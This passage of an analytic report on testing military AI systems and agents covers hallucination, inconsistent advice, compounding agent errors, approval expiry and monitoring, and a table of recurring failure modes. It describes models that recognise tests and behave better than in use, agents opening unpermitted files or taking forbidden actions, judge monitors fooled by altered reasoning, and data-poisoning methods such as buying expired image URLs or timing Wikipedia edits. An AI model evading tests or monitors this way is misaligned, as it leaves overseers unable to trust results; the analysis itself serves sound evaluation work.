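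All of these games differ from real use. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. More likely, a planning staff would ask a model for options and a commander would choose among them. To test that use, researchers would give the same crisis to staffs with and without the model, then have experts compare the plans without knowing which staff wrote which. None of these studies did so. They can show that a model will recommend a nuclear strike under certain instructions, which helps testers know what to look for, but they cannot show how often it would do so in a headquarters or whether anyone there would follow the recommendation.

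### Invented facts

A more ordinary danger is that a model makes something up. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as text that is fluent and well formed but inaccurate or unsupported by outside evidence.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on impossible programming requests, which either asked for something theory rules out or named something that doesn't exist. One large model credited a fictitious "Hirsch-Tanaka" method to a mixture of real and invented authors. Models sometimes warned the user that something was wrong but invented an answer anyway. The three models that invented answers least often gave such a warning with 29 percent of their invented answers, and the two oldest models with 4 percent.

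Programmers can catch a language model's fabrications more easily than intelligence officers can. A program usually crashes when it calls a made-up function, but a made-up battalion in an intelligence summary triggers no error. It may reach a map, and then a second summary that cites the map.

Armies can adapt this kind of test by asking a model about 100 real enemy units and 100 fictitious ones, in random order. Testers could then report how many real units it describes correctly and how many fictitious ones it describes at all. They need both numbers because a model that refused every question would describe no fictitious units but would be useless.

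Scores on public question sets are a poor substitute, since a model may have seen the questions in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points in both law and ethics when the questions were reworded. Staff officers don't phrase their questions like a published exam, so the lower score is a better guide to the accuracy they will get. As with image detectors, the remedy is sequestered data, here questions that military specialists write and keep from the vendor.

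### Advice that changes from run to run

A model can also give different answers to the same question. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) measured how much the meaning of crisis recommendations that models wrote in their own words differed between runs. All the models were inconsistent. GPT-4 was the most inconsistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the least. Answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, probably because there were fewer sensible ways to respond.

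Lowering the temperature reduces this variation but may not remove it. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that repeated runs can differ substantially even at settings users expect to produce identical output.

Variation in a model's advice is not always a fault, since two competent officers may also recommend different responses to a blockade. Testers therefore need to separate differences that matter from those that don't. If ten runs all advise a commander to keep sending aid but differ on the wording of the announcement, the advice is stable enough. If seven advise restraint and three advise an attack, a commander who sees only one run can't tell how arbitrary its advice is. An inexpensive remedy is to ask the model the same question many times and show the commander the range of answers and how often each came up.

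### How errors build up in an agent

An agent's mistakes can accumulate, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. Suppose an agent plans a supply convoy in 20 steps and gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all 20 steps are right is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

or 82 percent. With 50 steps it is 61 percent, and with 100 steps 37 percent.

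Both conditions matter. Up to 99 percent of missions could be free of error if the errors all fall in the same few difficult missions, but only 80 percent if no two errors share a mission. Correction makes a larger difference. An agent that notices and repairs half its errors is effectively 99.5 percent reliable per step and completes 90 percent of its missions correctly. But an unnoticed error can spoil every later step. If step 3 chooses a bridge too weak for the trucks, the remaining 17 steps may be well planned but depend on a route the trucks can't use.

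Testing complete missions takes about as much work as testing individual steps, and it also reveals faults in how the steps fit together. For a 20-step mission to succeed 95 percent of the time, each step must be about 99.74 percent reliable. Showing that each step is this reliable, with 95 percent confidence, takes nearly 1,170 steps without an error. Showing the mission success rate directly, with the same confidence, takes 59 complete missions without an error, or 1,180 steps.

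Testers have to grade the steps an agent takes as well as its final output. An agent may produce a good convoy plan after opening files it had no permission to read, or by calling a tool with the wrong settings and getting lucky.

### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues asked in August 2026 whether existing test methods can cope with AI agents in command and control. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. The practices cover eight qualities, including performance, security and teamwork with people, at three stages: single components, the assembled system and the system in service. The researchers examined what each practice assumes about the item being tested. They found eight assumptions and argue that all eight hold less well for agents.

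Testers assume they can sort a system's behaviour into classes and try one example of each. But an agent that allocates forces might move a maintenance unit between two support areas, or it might move the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both actions count as reassigning a unit, so a tester who tried only the first would miss the second, which could lose the battle.

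Testing also relies on knowing a system's inputs, but an agent that tracks ships, for example, chooses which radars and aircraft to query. If it queries different sources in bad weather, testers can't easily tell whether the weather or the choice of sources made it less accurate. Anything it reads may also contain hostile instructions.

Another assumption is that the system's connections stay fixed. In a coalition, a partner country's agent may join the network after testing ends, with its own rules of engagement and chain of authority. The list of connections that the testers certified is then out of date.

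Testing also assumes repeatability. Two staffs may give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans, even though neither has made a mistake. Judging each plan on its own merits does not show how much the agent's plans vary.

Most test regimes treat test results as current until someone changes the system. But an agent with a memory changes as it works, and because its software version stays the same, nothing prompts a retest. When one watch officer relieves another, the agent passes on its own inferences along with sensor observations, and the new officer may be unable to tell them apart.

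Testers also need a fixed objective to judge an agent against. An agent that coordinates several headquarters may reorder their priorities because the intelligence has changed, which is its job, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The new list can look the same in both cases.

AI agents that pass their tests individually may still fail together, though engineers usually expect a tested component to behave much the same inside a larger system. For example, if separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance, each plan may be sound, yet the three may place the same battalion in three different locations. This fault appears only when somebody combines the plans. Models that are safe alone may also be unsafe in combination. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which an attacker who combined two models got unsafe results 43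 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent using either model alone.

Finally, test regimes depend on a person to supervise the system and step in. If an agent proposes new assignments faster than an officer can check them, the approval rate may approach 100 percent. That could mean that the agent is excellent or that officers are trusting it too readily, which is known as automation bias. The researchers suggest recording when and why officers reject proposals.

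Some of these problems predate AI agents. The companies behind the Navy's colliding drone boats had trouble getting parts to work together, and no agent was involved. Memory, shifting priorities and a free choice of sources are more specific to agents. Richard and colleagues base their argument on reading about test methods rather than on observed agent failures. They ran no tests, and their military examples are hypothetical. They acknowledge that classified programmes or informal practice may already fill some of the gaps.

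### Where the argument from test to field breaks

Suppose testers run the shipping agent 500 times and it produces a correct picture in 485 runs, or 97 percent. The army argues that the agent will be about as accurate at sea because it will still be the same agent, doing the same job in the same conditions.

That argument has several flaws once the agent has been in service for six weeks. The agent's memory now contains notes from that period, some of them wrong. It has learned to prefer certain sensors, an allied agent has joined the network, and a new group of officers has started to ask it different questions. The numbers in the test report, including the 97 percent, are still accurate for the agent that was tested, but the agent and its use have changed since then.

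This is why Richard and colleagues say the weakness is in the argument rather than in the claim or the evidence. More trials before fielding would not fix this, because they would only measure the earlier agent more precisely. Erasing the memory every night would help a great deal, but the agent would lose the continuity between watches that the navy wanted it for.

### Models that recognise a test

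The argument could also fail if a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in real use.

In AI developers' own evaluations, some models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. These remarks help testers, but a model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. The models in these evaluations are commercial, but the Pentagon wants vendors' newest models in use within 30 days of release.

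An agent that recognises tests could make their results very misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent takes a forbidden action in 5 percent of tasks it believes are real and 0.1 percent of tasks it believes are tests. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5, or about 0.6 percent. The rate in the field, where the agent believes the tasks are real, will be 5 percent. Running ten times as many trials would not correct the error.

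A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Payne's models led countries called State Alpha and State Beta. A model that treated this as a game may have played to win, in which case its readiness to use nuclear weapons would reveal little about the advice it would give a real commander. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences, which may have convinced the models of 2023 but is less likely to convince current ones.

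Testers can run the same task in several versions, some with obvious signs of a test, such as fictional country names, and some without. If the agent behaves differently across versions, the results from the more artificial ones are unreliable. If it behaves the same, the result is only mildly reassuring, since the agent may have recognised every version as a test. A better method is to let the agent work on live data while nobody acts on its output, because the data then contain no signs of a test. However, this method does not show how the agent behaves once its actions take effect.

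### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable". They think testers could support narrower ones if the methods mature. Four of these are the most practical:

| Claim | How testers could support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works within a stated mission, such as planning road convoys in one region | Draw test scenarios from across that mission | The enemy can push the mission outside its limits |
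| It reaches its answers by acceptable steps | Record and grade every query, tool call and handover | People grade slowly, and automated graders make mistakes |
| It cannot take certain actions | Put software between the agent and its tools that blocks forbidden actions | Some dangers are impossible to write as a rule |
| Its results vary no more than a stated amount | Repeat the same tasks with the same tools and starting memory | The result holds only for that memory and those tools |

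The idea of a stated mission comes from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. A similar declaration might be possible for peacetime convoy planning. A battle is much harder to describe in advance, because the enemy is trying to create conditions that nobody listed.

Testers will probably need another model to grade an agent's steps at scale, and that model needs testing too. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised a judge model's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to find cases worth a person's attention, not to certify a system.

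Blocking software looks like the most valuable of the four. Engineers can test whether it stops an agent from sending an order outside the headquarters without an officer's approval, for example, much as they test conventional software. It also works whether or not the agent recognises that it is being tested. But nobody can write a rule that blocks every misleading summary, and a rule against leaving the main attack unscreened would require the software to understand the plan.

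Variation between runs limits what any other measurement can show. Seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents reported improvements smaller than the normal difference between runs, according to a 2026 analysis cited by Richard and colleagues. A contractor who claims that a new arrangement of agents is 3 percent better should first have to show how much the old one's results varied from run to run.

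The researchers add that, for agents that change in service, testers should be able to detect a change in behaviour, trace it to its source and correct it everywhere. A simple test of correction is to tell the convoy agent that a bridge has been destroyed, then measure how long it takes for every agent that receives its plans to stop using the bridge. For groups of agents, testers can plant a known error in one agent's output and check whether the others catch it or pass it on with growing confidence.

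### Limited missions, monitoring and expiry

If test evidence goes out of date while a system is in use, approving the system once isn't enough. Richard and colleagues describe approval as a continuing process in which the system is fielded in stages and monitored in service, and approval lapses under certain conditions.

The convoy agent could start by planning alongside the staff, who compare its plans with their own but don't use them. Next it could propose plans that an officer checks in full, and later handle routine convoys in safe areas with lighter checks. Introducing the agent in stages limits the damage from an early fault, and the first stage makes it harder for the agent to recognise a test. But success at one stage is only partial evidence that the agent will succeed at the next. An agent that plans safe convoys well for three months has had no practice with ambushes, and its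 memory may now contain habits that suit only quiet roads.

Monitoring can be slow to detect a decline. Suppose officers check a random 50 of the agent's plans each week, and its error rate rises from 1 percent to 3 percent. If three or more errors in a week trigger an alarm, there will be a false alarm about once every 72 weeks while the error rate is still 1 percent, which is tolerable. But after the rise, the alarm will take more than five weeks on average to go off. Checking more plans would shorten the delay, but it would use up staff time that the agent was meant to save.

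Automated monitors can check every task for unusual patterns, such as a sudden change in which tools the agent uses. But if a monitor keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, a slow decline may become part of that baseline. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as the testers approved it, feed it some of the same live tasks and compare the results. A difference shows people where to look but doesn't prove a fault, because the agent in service may have learned something true since it was approved.

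Approvals usually continue until somebody objects, but one with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it. An army might approve the convoy agent for 90 days or 2,000 plans, whichever comes first, and end the approval early if the vendor replaces the model, the agent gains a new tool or its plans differ too often from the frozen copy's. The army should also name the officer who must decide on renewal. Medical device regulators already let manufacturers agree in advance which changes will not need a fresh approval, and armies could do the same for minor updates.

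The expiry dates and thresholds would be guesses at first. Richard and colleagues say it is unresolved how much an agent's behaviour must change before it should be retested or withdrawn. Renewal can also become a formality, especially in wartime, when a headquarters that depends on an agent will not want to switch it off because its certificate has expired. Expiry is therefore credible only if the staff can still do the work without the agent and a test team has the time and money to repeat the tests.

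These remedies leave open how reliable an agent must be. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that military systems built on such models should meet the existing risk thresholds for other systems whose failure can kill. They reject average human performance as the standard because AI fails differently from people and less predictably. They also object to letting AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

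Khlaaf and West's standard would rule out many uses of agents. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails in fewer than one in 10,000 missions, testers would need about 30,000 missions without a failure, and they would have to start again with each new model. That much testing is excessive for summaries and draft plans that an officer has time to check, and comparing the agent with existing staff is more useful. Khlaaf and West's argument is stronger for actions that could kill someone. Testing alone is unlikely to justify letting an agent take such actions, so it is safer to block them in software and leave them to a person who has the time and information to decide.

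## Which failure modes recur across tests, audits, threat assessments and research?

Language models invent facts in laboratory tests, but no published account of a military operation describes a model adding a nonexistent battalion to a map. War reporters, auditors, security agencies and researchers have documented much more thoroughly that detectors lose accuracy in new regions. A planner with a small test budget would probably start with the detectors, but the difference in documentation may reflect who looked for each failure as much as how often it happens.

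The table compares seven failures across five kinds of source. Each cell gives the strongest evidence that sources of that kind provide:

- **Seen in use:** it happened while people relied on the system for real work.
- **Shown in a realistic test:** it happened in a trial with real equipment or typical users.
- **Shown in a laboratory:** it happened on stored data, in a simulation or in a survey experiment.
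- **Warned of:** officials or researchers expect it but describe no clear instance.
- **Absent:** none of the sources cited for that column describes it.

| Failure mode | Operational tests | Audits | Threat assessments and security guidance | Research | Incidents in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost accuracy in new conditions** | Shown in a laboratory (contested) | Warned of (contested) | Warned of | Shown in a laboratory | Seen in use |
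| **Unrepresentative test data or test articles** | Shown in a realistic test (contested) | Warned of | Warned of | Shown in a laboratory | Seen in use (contested) |
| **Integration faults** | Shown in a realistic test | Warned of | Warned of | Warned of (contested) | Absent (contested) |
| **Change after testing** | Absent | Warned of | Warned of | Warned of | Absent |
| **Corruption and manipulation** | Absent | Absent | Warned of (contested) | Shown in a laboratory | Seen in use, civilian systems only |
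| **Misplaced reliance** | Absent | Absent | Warned of (contested) | Shown in a laboratory | Seen in use (contested) |
| **Invented or inconsistent output** | Absent (contested) | Absent | Absent | Shown in a laboratory | Absent |

Readers could reasonably grade the contested cells differently. The Air Force's missile detector failed on data from an unfamiliar sensor, but the test covered only the program itself, so the failure is a laboratory result even though it appears in the column for operational tests. DOT&E, the operational test office, found that some test articles did not match the fielded system, but that finding covers weapons of every kind, not only AI.

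Maven's start in Somalia could count in two rows. Operators found the software useless there, which is firm evidence of lost accuracy. The earlier demonstration probably used unrepresentative video, but this is inferred.

Both drone-boat accidents happened in trials, so there is no published case of an integration fault in a fielded military AI system. The closest laboratory case is the experiment in which an attacker deliberately caused a fault by combining two models that were each safe alone. The best evidence of misplaced reliance in actual use concerns older automation. In 2003, Patriot crews trusted labels generated by hand-written rules. Officials have given conflicting accounts of whether reliance on AI contributed to the strike on the school at Minab.

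The Air Force's planning tools made subtle mistakes in front of officers, but nothing published indicates that the tools invented facts or changed their answers from run to run. A looser definition of the last row would include these mistakes.

The "absent" grades for operational tests are the least certain in the table. DOT&E's annual report devotes more than 250 pages to individual programmes, and a fault in an AI component could easily appear there as an ordinary software problem.

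### What intelligence and security agencies warn of

In its March 2026 annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) treats AI mainly as something countries use. It notes that AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars, calls for "careful human engineering" to reduce the risks of autonomy before wide deployment, and insists that people must keep control of the machines. This warning concerns supervision in general, so it only weakly supports the "misplaced reliance" row.

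Neither the AI section nor the cyber section of the assessment mentions an attack on an AI model. The cyber section covers threats to networks and infrastructure from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs. The previous year's edition had a similar focus. According to Defense One (2026), that edition's main AI concerns were Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones, and China's plan to become the leading AI power by 2030.

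The assessment's omission of attacks on military AI is weak evidence that none have occurred. It concentrates on the most direct threats of the coming year, and the U.S. Intelligence Community can give policymakers more information in a classified setting. Analysts may know of no such attacks, or they may know of some and not wish to publish them. The assessment is more useful on the new conditions that systems may face after testing. In Ukraine, both sides now devise measures and countermeasures within weeks, so a detector that passes its tests in April may face different camouflage by June.

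Agencies that protect computer systems are much more worried about attacks on AI. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other agencies, is partly for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. It deals at length with data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to make the model misbehave.

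One method exploits the way developers share large image collections, often as a list of web addresses, each with a caption. Anyone who trains a model on such a list downloads the pictures again. If a website's owner lets its registration lapse, an attacker can buy the address and put a different picture there, and the model will learn that picture under the old caption. NSA estimates that enough addresses for effective poisoning cost roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Curators can defeat this by publishing a hash of each picture, a short code computed from the original file, so that users can discard any picture that no longer matches.

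Another method is to edit Wikipedia pages just before the site releases a copy of its contents, which it does twice a month on a known schedule. Volunteers then have no time to undo the damage before the copy is made. By one estimate, attackers could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way.

Developers often adapt a public model, and the NSA warns that such a model may have learned from poisoned data. An army that trains its launcher detector only on its own classified images faces little risk from data poisoned through expired websites.

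The guidance also covers accidental failures, such as an integration fault in which another part of the system starts sending distances in kilometres to a model trained on miles. To tell accidents from attacks, NSA suggests that a slow decline in performance probably means conditions have drifted, while a sudden, dramatic change more likely means somebody is interfering. This rule is a sensible first guess for an office network but a poor one in war. Maven did far worse in snow than in the desert, with no sign that anyone had tampered with it, and a backdoor has no effect that a monitor can detect until someone presents the trigger.

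The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) makes the stronger claim that joint reporting on AI data security has confirmed that "adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". It adds that research from 2025 found that several organisations had been victims. The guidance, which was updated in March 2026 and co-signed by the NSA, the NCSC and agencies from five other countries, names no attacker, victim or date for either claim.

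The joint reporting is probably NSA's guidance, which has the same subject and some of the same authors. If so, the confirmation is weak, because NSA's guidance describes no real case of poisoning. Its prices and percentages come from a 2023 research paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues about what an attacker could do. The table therefore still lists corruption as "warned of", although the Australian guidance, taken literally, would justify "seen in use".

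Other official warnings are similar. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which NSA (2026) and its partners released in April, covers the particular risks of AI agents. NATO warned in its 2021 AI strategy that hostile actors would try to exploit weaknesses in allied AI, again without describing a case.

### What GAO found when it looked at purchases

Auditors have come closer to examining actual systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) reviewed 13 purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. Four of the purchases were military: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, a targeting aid for the Army's next infantry fighting vehicle, and Project Linchpin, which supplies the Army with AI infrastructure and testing services. The auditors chose these four for variety from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, so the results don't show how common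 any problem is across the Pentagon.

Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed had trouble working out how to test AI before and after signing a contract. NIST staff told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet. Maven's managers said the project started without documented requirements so that it could get new capabilities quickly, and that they later could not hold vendors accountable for what they delivered. The managers now write performance requirements into follow-on contracts and have given several vendors small contracts to test their products before making a larger commitment.

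Contracts can also rule out testing that officials want. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. It then had no right to make the vendor test the tool after the award.

More worryingly, none of the four agencies required officials to record lessons from AI purchases, and officials did not do so systematically. FEMA staff noticed that a model used to assess storm damage from aerial images struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart. They also expected it to lose accuracy in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but wrote nothing down, and FEMA renewed the arrangement for another 12 months before it retired the effort. Staff had observed the problem with dwellings but only predicted the loss of accuracy in new regions, so the audit cell in the table's first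 row says "warned of".

The Pentagon and the other three agencies agreed to start collecting lessons. GAO wants them to share the lessons through a government-wide repository, which could help a buyer of military detectors learn from FEMA's experience. Classified failures would presumably need a separate repository.

The auditors asked about buying AI, so they heard about contracts, tests and declining performance, and had less reason to hear about attacks, inattentive operators or invented facts. The "absent" grades for audits are therefore partly a result of the questions asked. An audit of a headquarters that uses these systems every day might well find these failures.

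### What has changed since 2023

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) is the most thorough independent study of the subject, though it is already partly out of date. It found that the Air Force's AI testing was largely "ad hoc and bespoke". The Air Force had not yet bought modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, and it had no repeatable way to measure how well people worked with AI. The Pentagon's operational test office had not published department-wide guidance on testing AI.

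That guidance now exists. The office issued its AI manual in 2024, and in its 2025 guidebook the Department of Defense urges programmes to involve testers from the start of development and to write testable requirements. The 2023 study is therefore no longer evidence that the Pentagon lacks AI test guidance. It is doubtful that practice has improved as much, given what officials told GAO about choosing test methods.

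The committee also found that published attacks required unimpeded access to a model and were unlikely to be practical against the protections on deployed Air Force systems. This was a fair objection to much of the research at the time, but it is weaker for the commercial language models that the Pentagon has since adopted. An enemy can often query a public version of the same model, and an indirect prompt injection requires only that the model read a document containing the attacker's instructions. DARPA's SABER programme should provide better evidence on physical systems, but its results are not public.

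The National Academies committee also warned that test methods at the time might not detect some backdoors before they were triggered, and it found no measures of how hallucination affects the tasks people use large models for. Researchers have since measured in the laboratory how often models hallucinate, but they have published very little on how hallucination affects a military staff.

### How much do repeated reports prove?

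Three reports of the same failure are much stronger evidence when they come from people who learned of it separately. Suppose a planner thinks there is an even chance that a failure is a serious problem in service, and that a report of it is twice as likely if it is serious as if it is not. Three independent reports raise the probability that it is serious to 89 percent. If two of the three only repeat the first, the probability rises to 67 percent, the same as for one report.

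Poisoning is the clearest example of repetition, since a laboratory finding seems to have come to be described as a confirmed threat in two steps. Maven is a milder example. It provides the best-known cases of systems losing accuracy in use, the National Academies committee made it a detailed case study, and GAO used it as one of two examples of lessons learned. The coverage of Maven's problems in war reporting, a scientific study and an audit is reason to be more confident that they happened, but not that other projects have the same ones.

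The way investigators ask questions can also produce agreement. GAO collected the problems that most of the five agencies had raised, grouped them into six areas, and then checked that all five agencies faced them. This method is reasonable for an audit, but an official who is asked whether testing AI is difficult will probably say yes. Unanimous agreement on a prepared list is therefore weaker evidence than five agencies raising the same problem unprompted.

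Missing reports cause the opposite error. Militaries classify many failures, and FEMA's example suggests that officials never write others down. Testers also tend to find the faults that their methods can detect. DOT&E describes surveys as often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. A survey will reveal a crew's frustration but probably not its excessive trust in a system, so DOT&E could test many AI systems this way and never record misplaced reliance.

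In the table, operational tests provide evidence only for the first three failures, all of which testers know from conventional weapons. Testers may still be looking mainly for familiar faults, or the newer ones may be rare. A fall in reported failures after 2025 would be equally hard to interpret, because it could reflect reduced oversight. According to Breaking Defense, GAO concluded that the staff cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" that the operational test office can provide.

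Some failures may be over-reported because they are easier to find. After an accident, investigators nearly always ask what the operator did, so they have a good chance of finding misplaced reliance on the system, but they rarely have the means to check whether someone poisoned a dataset years earlier.

### Rare, or just unrecorded?

Attacks on AI are common in research but missing from the public record of military operations. Either they rarely happen or nobody checks for them, and the incident record alone isn't enough to tell which.

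Suppose a force's detectors make 10,000 errors a year. If attacks cause 100 of them and investigators recognise one attack in 100, the force will record about one attack. If attacks cause one error and investigators always recognise attacks, it will also record one. The force has a serious problem in the first case but can reasonably spend its money elsewhere in the second.

To tell these cases apart, the force needs to know how many errors anyone examined for signs of an attack. If nobody examined any, the empty record is worthless as evidence. The force also needs to know how well investigators recognise attacks. Testers can measure this by planting attacks among ordinary errors without telling the investigators, then counting how many they identify.

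The force can then examine a random sample. If investigators check n errors, find no attack, and are known to recognise a share d of planted ones, attacks probably cause less than

3 / (n × d)

of all errors, at 95 percent confidence. This is the rule of three with an allowance for missed cases. With 300 errors and investigators who recognise half of the planted attacks, the limit is 2 percent. If they recognise only one planted attack in 20, it is 20 percent, and the search has revealed very little. The planted attacks also have to resemble what an enemy would really do, which is the hardest part to arrange.

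Civilian records offer a partial check. A study of web pages that had confused a phishing detector found that some had been manipulated, which is a reason to doubt that military systems have escaped manipulation. But phishing gangs attack every day, while an army that can blind its enemy's drones has good reason to save that ability for the start of a war. A low rate of attacks in peacetime, even if properly measured, is therefore a poor guide to the rate in wartime.

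Harm from updates should be easier to measure, because no enemy is hiding it. Audits, security guidance and research all warn about change after testing, but none of these sources describes a military system that got worse after an update. Few people would notice such a decline unless they ran the old and new versions on the same inputs. A force that made this comparison for every update over a year would know whether the warnings are exaggerated.

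Invented facts are probably the easiest failure to check for, because the evidence is already in the files. A headquarters that uses a language model could pick 300 of its past summaries at random, take one factual statement from each and have an analyst trace it to a source. If every statement has support, probably fewer than 1 percent of the statements in its summaries are invented. If ten statements have no support, the headquarters has found a failure that its incident record missed.

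## How should an oversight report organise the findings?

Suppose crews testing the vehicle detector from the reconnaissance-drone example discover that it misses trucks with an orange panel on the cab roof. Armies use such panels so that friendly pilots can recognise vehicles from the air. At each of 40 sites, a drone films the same truck with a bare roof and then with a panel. The detector finds the truck at 36 sites when the roof is bare, but at only 6 when it has a panel.

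A commander who hears of this must decide whether to use the detector this month and what to tell the crews. A minister or defence secretary must decide whether to keep buying it. Legislators set its budget and the rules for testing it, and auditors later check whether anyone fixed the fault. The commander needs to know the colour of the panel. Legislators don't need that detail, but they do need to know whether other detectors have the same fault and who has to correct it. Several of the 26 numbered questions in the August 2026 letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren are about who decides something, by what criteria and on what timeline.

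### Existing formats

The operational test office, DOT&E, arranges its annual report by owner and then by system. The fiscal 2025 edition has chapters for department-wide programmes, each military department, special operations and missile defence, but none for AI. In its reports on individual systems, the office judges whether the testing was adequate, assesses effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality, and recommends fixes. According to U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the law on the office once required its director to report first whether testing was adequate and then whether the results confirmed that the items were "effective and suitable for combat". Congress moved this requirement to a separate section in 1989, and it still applies. The order is sensible because it discourages readers from trusting a good result from a poor test. In fiscal 2025, for example, some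 networks and subsystems were off-limits to the testers who carried out cyberattacks, so a favourable survivability rating under that restriction means less.

Rating every system on the same qualities also lets the office count how many systems have each one. In fiscal 2025, it found 3 of 13 systems suitable (23 percent, compared with 48 percent over the previous nine years) and 6 of 12 survivable (50 percent, compared with 30 percent). The format is less useful for connecting faults across systems. The office's summary lists common problems, such as immature software and insufficient training, but gives no count of the systems that had each one.

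GAO arranges its work by the questions it sets out to answer and by its recommendations, and then follows each recommendation for years. In an earlier review, it recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but a year before that date it had sent GAO nothing further. This format lets an auditor quickly see who still has to do what, but a commander learns little from it because most of the recommendations concern management.

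An oversight report should use status labels carefully. In a review of how the Pentagon governs and buys AI, the department's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2025) marks a recommendation "resolved" once managers have agreed to act or proposed a suitable action, but many readers would take the word to mean that the problem had been fixed. The inspectors mark a recommendation "closed" only after they verify the correction.

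### GAO's review of responsible AI

Reviews of responsible AI start from a list of principles and check whether projects follow them. GAO's October 2026 report on the Pentagon is the main recent example. The Pentagon's principles are six tenets from a 2021 memo. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), they mainly stress department-wide oversight, verification, "real-time monitoring" and cooperation with allies. In 2022 the department turned the tenets into a plan with 64 tasks.

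GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. They were the five military services, two intelligence agencies, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

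| Subject | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| **Requirements** | Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the tenets |
| **Operational risks** | Six said their offices had identified risks, and four said they had not |
| **Continuous monitoring after fielding** | Seven expected it, and three did not know |

Any system has some risk in operation, so the four offices that identified no risks may not have looked yet, and their answers are not necessarily better than those of the six that did identify risks. The three respondents who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because somebody has to plan the staff and money for it before fielding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly excuse these answers.

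Totals for each question also don't show which gaps occurred in the same project. Between four and seven projects could have had at least one of these gaps, depending on how many of the three respondents who were unsure about monitoring were also among the four without matching requirements.

GAO also examined the people meant to help. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest while the department restructured the division's parent office. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished. Two survey comments are more useful to testers than these counts. A Marine Corps respondent wrote that the responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent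 wrote that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

GAO cautions that ten cases cannot show how common its findings are across the department, which had reported 378 AI uses and probably has more. Even a random sample of ten would have been too small, because a finding in three of the ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

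A report organised by principle describes how an office manages a project and can catch neglect before anything goes wrong. But a project could satisfy all six tenets on paper and still produce a detector that misses most trucks. Principles also change. Officials answered the survey in the summer of 2025, and the following January Hegseth's strategy specified that responsible AI must use models free of company restrictions on lawful military uses. GAO describes this as a clarification, but it is little like monitoring or verification, so the same ten officials might now answer differently. Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, so an office that departs from them has not necessarily broken a rule, although a report that lists projects under each tenet could give that impression.

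### One finding filed five ways

The fault with the orange panel could go in a different place under each layout:

| Layout | Where the finding goes | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| **By system** | The vehicle detector's entry, under effectiveness | Any link to other detectors trained on the same footage |
| **By failure mode** | Missed vehicles, beside similar faults in other detectors | An overall judgement of whether to field this detector |
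| **By life-cycle stage** | Crew trials, where testers found it, or training data, where it may have begun | Half of the story, whichever stage the author picks |
| **By cause** | "Unknown", or under somebody's guess | The finding itself, until an investigation ends |
| **By assurance claim** | The claim that the detector finds 85 percent of vehicles | Any fault that contradicts no stated claim |

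Organising the findings by failure mode helps a research agency decide what to study, because it shows which faults recur. But it works poorly for a minister with a contract to sign, who would have to collect one detector's faults from a dozen chapters.

Organising findings by life-cycle stage suits auditors who want to know where a process broke down. GAO's AI framework uses the stages of design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. But testers find most faults in a later stage than the one where engineers created them. If the report files the finding about the panel under crew trials, the team that labelled the training footage may never read about it. Readers who find it under training data instead may not realise that every test before the crew trials missed it.

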